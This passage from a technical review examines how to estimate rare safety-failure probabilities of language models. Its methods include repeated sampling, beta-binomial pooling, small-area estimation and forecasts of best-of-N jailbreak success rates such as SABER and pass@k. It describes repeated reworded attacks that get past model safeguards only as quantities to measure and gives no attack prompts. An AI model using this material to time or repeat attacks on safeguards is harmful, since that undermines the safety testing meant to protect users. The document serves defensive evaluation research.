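A failure probability measured on one wording applies only to that wording. The risk of the request as a whole has no single value until someone specifies how often people use each wording. Suppose users chose evenly among the original request about prejudice and its 25 paraphrases, and Llama failed only on the worst one, with probability 0.28. The average failure probability would be 0.28/26, or about 1.1%, roughly 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box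 Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about whole sets of prompts, where changing the distribution of prompts changes the quantity being measured.

The system prompt can also affect how often a model fails. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled 25 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests at temperature 0.2. Their judge flagged 485 of the 7,825 answers when the system prompt had no safety instructions and 46 when it included a short paragraph of safety instructions. Under StrongREJECT's own scoring rules, the count fell from 466 to 102.

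### Accelerated prompt stress testing

Engineers sometimes test electronics under heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models by repeating the same prompts at several temperatures. The main test used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, with five prompts in each of 18 risk categories. Four models gave 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8.

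How much the models differed depended heavily on what counted as a failure. These are the average failure rates of two of the models at temperature 0:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

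Broadwater contrasts the last row with benchmark scores from three answers per prompt, also at temperature 0. On those scores, the two models looked almost equally safe (0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS, where 1 is perfect). The paper presents this as evidence that shallow testing hides real differences. But an average over three answers per prompt has the same expected value as one over a hundred, so the number of answers can't explain such a large gap. The benchmark gives half credit to an answer that doesn't clearly refuse, and scoring the hundred answers that way gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the scores from three answers. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge labelled the answers.

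The effect of temperature was inconsistent here too. In a preliminary test on other prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at temperature 0.8.

### How failure probabilities vary across prompts

Broadwater and Broadwater compare shallow and deep testing more cleanly, because they used the same judge and settings for both. They gave two models 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts at temperature 0.2, first sampling five answers per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150. The last row of the table is calculated from their overall failure rates.

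| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 answers per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 answers per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts expected to fail in 150 answers if all had the same failure probability | 5,694 | about 3,500 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and most of Gemma's. The last row shows how unevenly the failures were spread across prompts. Only 27% of the prompts ever failed for Qwen, whereas practically all of them would have if they had been equally likely to fail. Those 27% failed on about 28% of their answers on average. For Gemma, only 5% of the prompts ever failed, on about 12% of their answers on average.

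These counts depend on an imperfect judge. One of the researchers scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and disagreed with the judge on 40. Of the 100 answers that the judge had labelled safe, the researcher considered 19 to be failures. If those 100 are typical, both models fail much more often than the table shows, and some of the prompts with no recorded failures did produce failures.

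Larsen's data show a similar concentration with a different judge and different prompts. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%, produced any full compliance in 20 answers. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was just two. Many of the high rates came from one subject. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 45.9% of its answers to the 112 requests about copyrighted material, against 5.9% of its answers overall. (Twenty answers would usually miss a failure probability below a few per cent.)

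Prompts that look clean in these smaller tests can still have very different failure probabilities. After 150 clean answers, the 95% upper bound on a prompt's failure probability is still 2%. The experiment by Angell and colleagues can detect much lower probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% of the 313 requests were flagged within 10,000 answers. If all the requests had the same failure probability, it would be about 0.00013, and only 1.3% of them would be flagged within 100 answers. The direct test on 100 original requests found 11%.

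The failure probabilities must therefore be spread widely, with most of them near zero and a few much higher. About six in ten requests to Llama-3.1-8B had no flags in 100 answers but at least one flag in 10,000 answers, so their failure probabilities were low but not zero. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests had no flags in 10,000 answers, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability for any one of them is 0.03%.

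## Estimating many prompts together: the theory of partial pooling and small-area estimation

An evaluator who samples 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has 20,000 answers, but only 20 for any one prompt. Several methods use all 20,000 to estimate each prompt's failure probability. How much weight the other prompts should get depends on how similar the prompts' failure probabilities are, and the large samples described above showed that these can differ by orders of magnitude.

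With no pooling, the evaluator estimates each prompt's failure probability from that prompt's answers alone. The raw rate is an estimate of this kind, and so is the estimate from the method of Kher and colleagues, which gives every prompt a separate beta distribution. With complete pooling, the evaluator assumes that all prompts have the same failure probability and reports the overall average for each one. Partial pooling moves each raw rate part of the way towards the overall average, and moves it further when the prompt has fewer answers. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

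Giving each prompt a separate prior can distort even the average estimate across prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts fail 1% of the time on average, and the evaluator gives each one a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With k failures in 20 answers, the estimate is (k + 1)/22, which averages about 5.5% over the prompts, and adding more prompts doesn't reduce this error. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on prompts that test whether models invent software packages. The raw rate was 4% for both models tested, while separate uniform priors gave 7%.

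### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model assumes that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The average of this distribution is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that the prompts are more alike. For a prompt with failure probability p, the chance of k failures in n answers is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

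p^(a+k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1).

This is another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its average, the posterior mean, is the pooled estimate:

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as a failures in a + b extra answers. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, call such imaginary observations phantom data. They also write the estimate as a weighted average, which in this notation is

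w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = n/(a + b + n).

Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 19.8, so that the average failure probability is 1% and the prior carries as much weight as 20 answers. With 20 real answers per prompt, w is one half, so each estimate lies halfway between the prompt's raw failure rate and 1%.

| Failures in 20 answers | Expected prompts out of 1,000 | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
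|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 868 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 89 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 27 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 15% | 8% |

(The other six prompts have four or more failures.) If the model is right, the typical error over all the prompts is 1.5 percentage points for the pooled estimates, 2.2 points for the raw rates, and 2.2 points if the evaluator reports 1% for every prompt.

The weight w rises with the number of answers, from 20% for a prompt with five answers to 91% for one with 200. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling. It recommends partial pooling partly because such methods leave some prompts with many more answers than others. If every prompt has the same number of answers and the evaluator knows nothing else about the prompts, pooling doesn't change how they rank.

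### Fitting a and b

The evaluator estimates a and b from the counts for all the prompts. Averaging over the unknown p, the model gives k failures in n answers the probability

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k)/B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers fail and B is the beta function. A common method picks the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. A simpler one matches the average and variance of the counts. If m is the average failure probability, the average count is nm and the variance is

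nm(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1)].

Suppose the counts average 0.2 failures per prompt, so m is 1%, and have a variance of 0.377. If all the prompts were equally likely to fail, the variance would be only 0.198. The bracket must therefore equal 0.377/0.198, or about 1.9, which gives a + b of about 20 and a of about 0.2.

The same difference appears in the counts. The thousand equally risky prompts in the earlier ranking example gave 818 prompts with no failures and 17 with two or more, while this example has 868 and 43. With one answer per prompt, the bracket always equals 1, so the evaluator needs repeated answers.

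Empirical Bayes methods use the single best-fitting pair of values for a and b. Fully Bayesian methods put priors on a and b and average over the plausible pairs. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, criticises applied work for often ignoring uncertainty in the fitted distribution, which affects how often the intervals contain the true values.

The counts also give almost no information about the lower end of the distribution. The example implies that about 31% of the prompts fail less than once in 10,000 answers, and about 12% less than once in a million. Both groups would almost always give 20 clean answers, so these shares come from the assumed shape of the beta distribution, which only larger samples can test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same assumption to predict how often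 repeated attacks succeed.

### Dangerous prompts that look clean

A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of giving 20 clean answers. Its pooled estimate is then 0.5%, a tenth of the true value. The raw rate of 0% is even further off, but the pooled estimate is more likely to mislead because it looks like a measurement. Few evaluators would conclude from 20 clean answers that a prompt never fails.

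Shrinkage also lowers this prompt's estimate on average. The prompt averages one failure in 20 answers, so its pooled estimate averages (0.2 + 1)/40, or 3%. Pooling reduces the total error over all prompts partly by allowing larger errors for the few that fail most.

In the example, about 53 of the 1,000 prompts have failure probabilities above 5%, and about 11 of these show no failures. Those 11 have the same data as the other 857 prompts with no failures, so no formula that uses only the counts can distinguish them. Sampling more answers would help separate them, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of giving another 100 answers without a failure.

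### Which prompts belong together

The beta-binomial model treats prompts as exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the model. Before seeing results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one prompt to fail more often than another, although their failure probabilities can differ.

Exchangeability is often a poor assumption for safety tests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts ask about weapons and fail 5% of the time on average, while the other 900 average 0.56%. The overall average is still 1%. If the evaluator fits the two groups separately and a + b is 20 in both, a clean weapons prompt gets an estimate of 2.5% and any other clean prompt gets 0.28%. Pooling all 1,000 prompts would give both kinds of clean prompt an estimate of about 0.5%.

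The choice of prompts also affects every estimate. Suppose the evaluator adds 1,000 harmless prompts that never fail. Refitting a and b by matching the average and variance lowers the estimate for every clean prompt from 0.5% to about 0.24%, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. A developer could unintentionally make dangerous prompts look safer this way.

Choosing prompts because they caused trouble before has the opposite effect, since the fitted average will be too high for ordinary prompts. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate the general problem on rated chatbot conversations. They oversampled answers that users had rejected, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not go away as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

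### Coverage on average and for each prompt

After 20 clean answers, the central 95% credible interval in the example runs from almost 0 to 3.8%. If the fitted distribution is right, intervals made this way contain the true failure probability for 95% of prompts overall, but for some dangerous prompts the coverage is much lower. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, its interval misses the true value whenever all 20 answers are clean. This happens 36% of the time, so the coverage for that prompt is only 64%.

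Coverage is even worse for a prompt far outside the fitted distribution. For a prompt that fails half the time, the interval would contain the true failure rate only about 6% of the time. An evaluator would notice about ten failures in 20 answers, but a sample with no failures from the 5% prompt gives no warning.

Hoff shows the same pattern for measurements with normally distributed errors. In an example where the groups vary as much as the measurement error, the formula gives 99.4% coverage for a group at the overall average and 41% for a group three standard deviations from it. Coverage approaches zero for groups further away, and Hoff points out that these are often the groups people worry about most.

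*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) defines average coverage for a fixed list of unknown values, so the definition applies even when the prompts were not drawn at random. But average coverage is a weak guarantee. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) notes that intervals that are right on average can be badly calibrated for the data at hand.

Average coverage can also fall below the nominal level. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, simulated test scores for small groups of students in US states. A standard model with one measure of variation between states gave 95% intervals that contained the true group average 72% of the time when the states were similar and 50% when they differed more, even though the simulation matched the model's assumptions about how states differ. A more flexible model, which let each regression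 coefficient vary between states by its own amount, raised coverage to 93% in both cases, but its errors were larger, about twice as large when the states were similar.

Some methods use other groups' data and still keep the stated coverage for every group. Hoff describes one for normally distributed data and applies it to household radon levels in 82 Minnesota counties. Its intervals were narrower than standard ones in 77 counties.

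However, if coverage has to hold for every prompt, pooling can't improve much on the ordinary upper bound for a prompt with no observed failures. Any failure probability below 13.9% gives 20 clean answers more than 5% of the time. If the interval for a clean result left out such a value, coverage at that value would be below 95%. The interval therefore has to reach 13.9%, however many other prompts the evaluator has tested. An interval that stops at 3.8% can have 95% coverage only on average across prompts.

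### Counting and flagging high-risk prompts

Pooled estimates make the prompts look more alike than they are. In the example, the variance of the pooled estimates is half that of the true failure probabilities, while the variance of the raw rates is twice that of the true probabilities. About 12 of the 1,000 prompts truly fail more than 10% of the time, but only six have pooled estimates above 10%, and 16 have raw rates above it.

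No single set of estimates is simultaneously best for the individual values, their ranking and their overall spread. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) discusses "triple-goal" estimates, which aim to do reasonably well at all three. This method estimates the distribution of failure probabilities across prompts, then assigns values from that distribution to the prompts in order of estimated rank. According to the paper, the resulting estimates depend heavily on the prior.

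An evaluator can instead report the posterior probability that each prompt's failure probability exceeds a threshold. *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* classifies an area as having high disease risk if the posterior probability that its risk exceeds a reference value is above a chosen cut-off. Researchers usually calculate this probability by simulation. For example, *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data* draws many values from the posterior distribution for each area in Chile and calculates the share above the threshold.

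With a threshold of 5%, the example gives:

| Failures in 20 answers | Pooled estimate | Probability that p is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3% | 18% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 47% |
| 3 | 8% | 74% |

These probabilities sum to 53 across all the prompts, which is the expected number above the threshold if the model is right. The probabilities also show how uncertain individual cases are. A prompt with two failures has a pooled estimate above 5%, but its true failure rate is slightly more likely than not to be below 5%. The estimate is an average over possible rates, and a small chance of much higher rates raises it.

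The evaluator also has to choose a cut-off. Flagging every prompt with a pooled estimate above 5% selects 43 prompts and finds about 25 of the 53 dangerous ones. Flagging every prompt with at least a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold selects 132 and finds about 42. The evaluator would have to flag all 1,000 prompts to include the 11 dangerous prompts that showed no failures.

### Small-area estimation

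Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem, because a survey may interview enough people to measure poverty in a state but only a handful in each county. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, mention a US law from the early 1990s that required new poverty estimates at least every two years for states, counties and school districts. Statisticians met such demands by combining each area's data with data from similar areas, which they call borrowing strength.

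The theory goes back to the statistician Charles Stein, who showed in 1956 that shrinkage reduces the total squared error when estimating three or more averages at once. It does not necessarily reduce the error of each estimate. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that shrinkage estimators do much worse than direct estimates for values far from the rest.

In 1979, Fay and Herriot adapted Stein's idea to estimate incomes in small places. Their model has two parts. The direct estimate for an area equals its true value plus a sampling error with variance d. The true value equals a prediction from a regression plus a difference specific to that area, and these differences have variance s². The model's estimate is

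γ × (direct estimate) + (1 − γ) × (prediction), where γ = s²/(s² + d).

If an area has few observations, d is large and the estimate stays close to the prediction. As the number of observations grows, d falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the area's own figure.

An evaluator can apply the Fay-Herriot model to language models by treating each prompt as an area and its raw rate as the direct estimate. In the example, s² and the average sampling variance are both 0.00047. Using that average as d gives a γ of one half, the same weight as in the beta-binomial model. Kawano and colleagues use the Fay-Herriot model for AI evaluation, but their areas are groups of tasks or conversations rather than single prompts.

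### Zero counts in the Fay-Herriot model

In practice, d is unknown, and the usual estimate for a proportion is r(1 − r)/n, where r is the raw rate. When r is zero, this gives d = 0 and γ = 1, so the model does not shrink the estimate at all. These are the results for the example, taking s² and the average of 1% as known:

| Failures in 20 answers | Estimated d | Weight on raw rate | Fay-Herriot estimate | Beta-binomial estimate |
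|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 17% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 9% | 1.9% | 5.5% |

The model treats results with no failures as exact and gives little weight to the failures, which is the opposite of what a safety evaluator needs. Another version of the model uses the log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), instead of the raw rate r, but the log-odds are infinite when r is zero. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) describes both problems.

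The same difficulty arises in real surveys. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) reports that the variance was missing, zero or close to zero in 12 of 300 areas. Wakefield and colleagues could not estimate it for 24 of the 115 districts in a survey of undernourished children in Zambia. In one of those districts, the survey covered two places and found 2 undernourished children out of 22 in one and 3 out of 33 in the other, so the rates were identical and the estimated variance was zero. When the researchers treated the district's data as missing, the model's estimate of its rate was 5.1%, with a 22% chance that it was in the worst fifth of districts. After they repaired the variance, these figures rose to 7.4% and 89.9%.

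That repair added data for an imaginary place with the national average rate. Another repair replaces each estimated variance with a smoothed one, based on the pattern across all areas. In the example, using the average d of 0.00047 for every prompt gives 0.5%, 3% and 5.5% again. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) smooths the variances by regression, but warns that the model's error estimates still tend to be too low because the model treats the smoothed variances as exact. *A spatial variance-smoothing area level model for small area estimation* (2022) addresses this by estimating the proportions and their variances together.

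Evaluators who have the failure counts can avoid the problem by modelling them directly. *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022) recommends this when data are too sparse for the Fay-Herriot model. A binomial model with a logit link assumes that

k_i follows a binomial distribution with n_i trials and probability p_i, and

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = prediction_i + v_i,

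where v_i is a normally distributed difference for prompt i. The logarithm applies to the unknown probability and not to the observed rate, so a count of zero causes no trouble. The log-odds scale also suits failure probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, because each tenfold drop in a small p lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. This model has no simple formula for the estimates, so software usually computes them by simulation. Wakefield and colleagues warn that binomial models can still shrink too much when data are sparse.

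### What predictors add and what they distort

An evaluator often knows more about a prompt than its failure count, such as its topic, how other models answered it or how a cheap automatic judge scored the answers. A regression can use this information to predict the prompt's failure probability, and partial pooling then shrinks the prompt's estimate towards that prediction instead of the overall average. Prompts with identical counts can therefore get different estimates. With the prior again worth 20 answers, a prompt with no failures in 20 answers gets an estimate of 3% if its predicted failure probability is 6%, and 0.05% if the prediction is 0.1%.

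A wrong prediction makes over-shrinkage worse. If the prompt with the 0.1% prediction actually fails 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of giving 20 answers without a failure, and its estimate is then a hundred times too low. A predictor that works well for most prompts can increase this risk, because it reduces the unexplained differences between prompts, s², and the model then gives less weight to each prompt's own answers.

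Kawano and colleagues found that pooling alone barely improved their estimates of a model's accuracy on different types of task, and that most of the improvement came from adding predictors. The best predictor was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. They also used the answers of two individual models, which were about equally good at predicting single results, but one was much more useful for predicting averages for whole task types. An evaluator therefore has to test a predictor at the level where the statistical model will use it.

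Other models' results can't reveal a weakness that only the target model has. If the developer recently changed how the target model handles one kind of request, predictions based on older models' results may be badly wrong for those prompts.

Judge scores can also improve the direct estimates before any pooling. In prediction-powered inference, a cheap judge scores every answer and people check a random sample. The estimate is the judge's average score plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores in the checked sample. This removes the judge's bias on average, but weak predictions can make the estimate less accurate. Kawano and colleagues tried the method on an automatically graded benchmark, using an earlier model's results in place of a judge's scores, and the errors were larger than without predictions. A version that adjusts the weight of the predictions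 largely avoided this. When failures are rare, the evaluator again needs very many human checks.

Evaluators can also group prompts by meaning. Llewellyn and colleagues convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cluster prompts with similar embeddings. Their model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same failure probability, so it uses complete pooling within clusters. Each cluster has its own uniform prior, with no pooling between clusters. The model treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives more weight to groupings that fit the counts well. The beta distribution makes this easy to calculate because the evaluator needs only the total failures and total answers in each cluster.

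Prompts with similar meanings can have very different failure probabilities, as Angell and colleagues found when they tested paraphrases. A clustering method that grouped such prompts would wrongly give them the same estimate. As a future extension, Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting the probabilities vary within clusters.

### Heavy-tailed and imprecise priors

Some models reduce over-shrinkage by allowing for a few extreme prompts. In the Fay-Herriot model, all areas with the same d have the same weight γ, so an area that truly differs from the rest is shrunk by the same proportion as one that differs by chance. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) replaces the normal distribution of differences between areas with a horseshoe prior. This prior has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so it gives most differences a high probability of being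 tiny but allows a few to be very large.

When a direct estimate is far from its prediction, the horseshoe moves it toward the prediction by only about 2d divided by the gap between them. If the gap is ten standard errors, the shift is about a fifth of a standard error, whereas the ordinary model with γ = ½ would move the estimate by five standard errors. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* describes another approach, which limits how far shrinkage can move any estimate.

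Both methods help with prompts that have already failed many times, but not with a dangerous prompt that has given 20 clean answers, because its raw failure rate of zero doesn't show that it is unusual. The horseshoe's peak at zero may even pull such a prompt's estimate closer to the average.

When a prompt has no observed failures, imprecise priors show more clearly than a single prior how much the estimate depends on prior assumptions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of plausible priors and reports the range of results. Suppose an evaluator thinks the average failure probability for a type of prompt is between 0.1% and 10%, and gives each prior the weight of 20 answers. After 20 answers without a failure, the estimate ranges from 0.05% to 5%. If one of the 20 answers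 is a failure, it ranges from about 2.6% to 7.5%.

The estimate also depends on how much weight the prior gets. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that the common choice of a weight of two observations puts estimates much too close to zero when no failures have been observed. With a prior average of 1% and no failures in 20 answers, the estimate is 0.09% if the prior has a weight of two and 0.5% if it has a weight of 20.

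An evaluator who is unsure about the weight can also use a range of weights. The estimates then spread out when the data contradict the prior, a property that *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) recommends for assessing system reliability. With a prior average of 1% and weights from two to 20, ten failures in 20 answers give estimates from about 26% to 46%. A range this wide is a sign that the prior doesn't fit the prompt. A result with no failures gives no such sign, because it is consistent with a prior that has a low average failure rate.

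Conservative Bayesian methods use the most pessimistic prior that fits a few stated beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares such a prior with a uniform one. Reaching the same confidence that the software will keep working takes at least as many failure-free uses under the conservative prior as under the uniform one.

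More clean answers lower all the estimates from an imprecise prior, but the ratio between the highest and lowest stays the same until the prompt produces a failure. In the example with prior averages from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates after 1,000 clean answers range from about 0.002% to 0.2%, so the highest is still a hundred times the lowest.

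## Tests of pooled estimates against larger samples

Researchers can test a pooled model by fitting it to a small part of a large dataset and comparing its predictions with the rest. Several studies of language models have done this, most of them checking a prediction about a whole set of prompts, such as the share that will fail at least once in 1,000 answers. Pooled models do well on these tests, but estimating each prompt's own failure probability is much harder.

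### Predicting the results of 1,000 attacks

SABER, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts how often an attacker succeeds after many tries. The researchers tested it on 159 harmful requests in 12 settings, one for each combination of three kinds of attack, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. In each setting they made 10,000 attempts per request. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random, fitted a beta-binomial model to the success counts and predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000), which is the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. They repeated this with five random draws.

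Each attempt rewords the request and then samples one answer, so the probability p in this test applies to a request under randomly chosen wordings, not to one fixed prompt.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over a beta distribution with parameters a and b gives the expected share of requests that survive all N attempts:

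1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N)/B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)],

where B is the beta function and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−a), so

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b).

The exponent a depends on how many requests have a success probability p near zero. The requests that have not succeeded after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and the share of a beta distribution below a small value x is proportional to x^a. When a is small, many requests have a tiny p, so the number that have not succeeded falls slowly with extra attempts.

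The most accurate version of SABER doesn't use C. It starts from the share of requests that fell within the first n attempts and uses only the exponent to go further:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

In one setting, at least one of 100 attempts succeeded for 63.4% of the requests, and the fitted a was about 0.16. Since 0.1^0.16 is 0.69, ten times as many attempts should still fail on about 69% of the remaining requests, which gives an ASR@1000 of about 75%. The study's average prediction was 74.3%, and the reference value was 75.2%.

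Across the 12 settings, SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 results in its table average 1.66.) SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the reference value was 88.6%.

The baseline treats each request's raw success rate as its true success probability, so it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding. Its forecast of the share of requests that succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the same as the share that had already done so after 100. The baseline was easy to beat because any model that allows for successes not yet seen should do better.

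Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, the more dangerous error for a safety evaluator. The attacks also succeeded often, at average rates of about 3% to 68% per attempt according to the fitted distributions. Extrapolating from 100 to 1,000 attempts depends mainly on requests with p between about 0.001 and 0.01, so the test gives little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. A later section covers forecasts that use extreme-value theory to extrapolate much further.

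The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 settings and clearly failed it in two. In those two, its predictions were still within 0.5 and 2.3 points of the reference values. A good forecast of the average is therefore weak evidence that the fitted distribution is right for individual requests.

The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the researchers estimated a most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, with 800 attempts, the average error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each and 3.5 points for 40 requests with twenty each. Ten attempts per request can be enough to forecast the overall share, but they give very little information about any single request.

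### Faults in earlier forecasting methods

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied the same forecasting problem and explained why two earlier methods do badly. They used 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in coding, mathematics and harmful requests. They predicted pass@k, the share of problems on which a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. For harmful requests, an attempt succeeds if it gets past the model's safeguards, so pass@k is the same as ASR@N.

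The most common method is log-log regression. The evaluator estimates pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts per problem, plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, and extends a straight line through the points. Kazdan and colleagues found several faults in this:

- All the points come from the same attempts. For a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k fully determines the estimates at all the others, but the regression treats them as separate evidence.
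- The points are not equally precise. With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error is 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100, yet ordinary regression gives both the same weight.
- A power law usually holds only for large k, and for some datasets it may not hold at all. At small k, the curve may follow a term that later becomes unimportant, and the line then continues the wrong trend.

On the real data, the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%.

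The other method places each problem's raw rate in one of several bins and fits a beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. The bins avoid a technical difficulty with raw rates of zero, but the method still treats noisy rates as exact. When Kazdan and colleagues tried it on success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted distribution had far too many problems near zero. On the real data, the method consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

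They instead fit the beta-binomial model directly to the counts, as SABER does. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. Problems that succeed often are almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts, so measuring them more precisely barely changes the forecast. For a simpler estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts on a problem with success probability p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 when k is 1,000. In a safety test, the fewest-successes rule would direct most of the answers to prompts that have looked safe.

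The paper gives exact errors for a simulation with 64 problems, 256 attempts in total and k = 1,000. These are the typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors:

| | Equal attempts per problem | Most attempts to problems with few successes |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This simulation favours the beta-binomial model, because its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution with a = b = 1. On the real data, which are a fairer test, Kazdan and colleagues report that their predictions were the closest to the reference values across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared errors were less than a tenth of the other methods'. However, they changed the fit and the allocation together and could not isolate the benefit of the allocation on real data. They also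 note that 10,000 attempts are too few to measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000.

Raw failure rates are misleading when earlier results determine how many answers each prompt gets. For example, if an evaluator samples each prompt until its first failure, the raw rate for a prompt that fails 10% of the time averages about 26%, because an early failure produces a very high rate. The beta-binomial fit doesn't have this problem, because the rule for choosing prompts depends only on results already in the data.

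### Tests on topics and task types

Small-area methods have had similar tests, mostly on how accurately models answer questions about different topics. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested an empirical Bayes estimate on four small open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. The estimate combines a topic's own average with a regression prediction, using the same kind of weights as the Fay-Herriot model. They drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark, estimated the accuracy for every topic and compared it with the accuracy on the full dataset, repeating this 1,000 times.

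On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimate and 20% lower than the regression alone. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. In another test, the researchers gave every topic the same number of questions:

| Questions per topic | Regression alone, compared with direct estimate | Combined estimate, compared with direct estimate |
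|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% lower | 19% lower |
| 20 | 3% higher | 16% lower |
| 50 | 52% higher | 14% lower |

The regression's bias doesn't shrink as topics get more questions, so the regression is less accurate than the direct estimates once those become precise. The combined estimate kept an advantage at all three sizes, but on one set of text-generation tasks with mostly large groups, its squared error was 60% higher than the direct estimate's.

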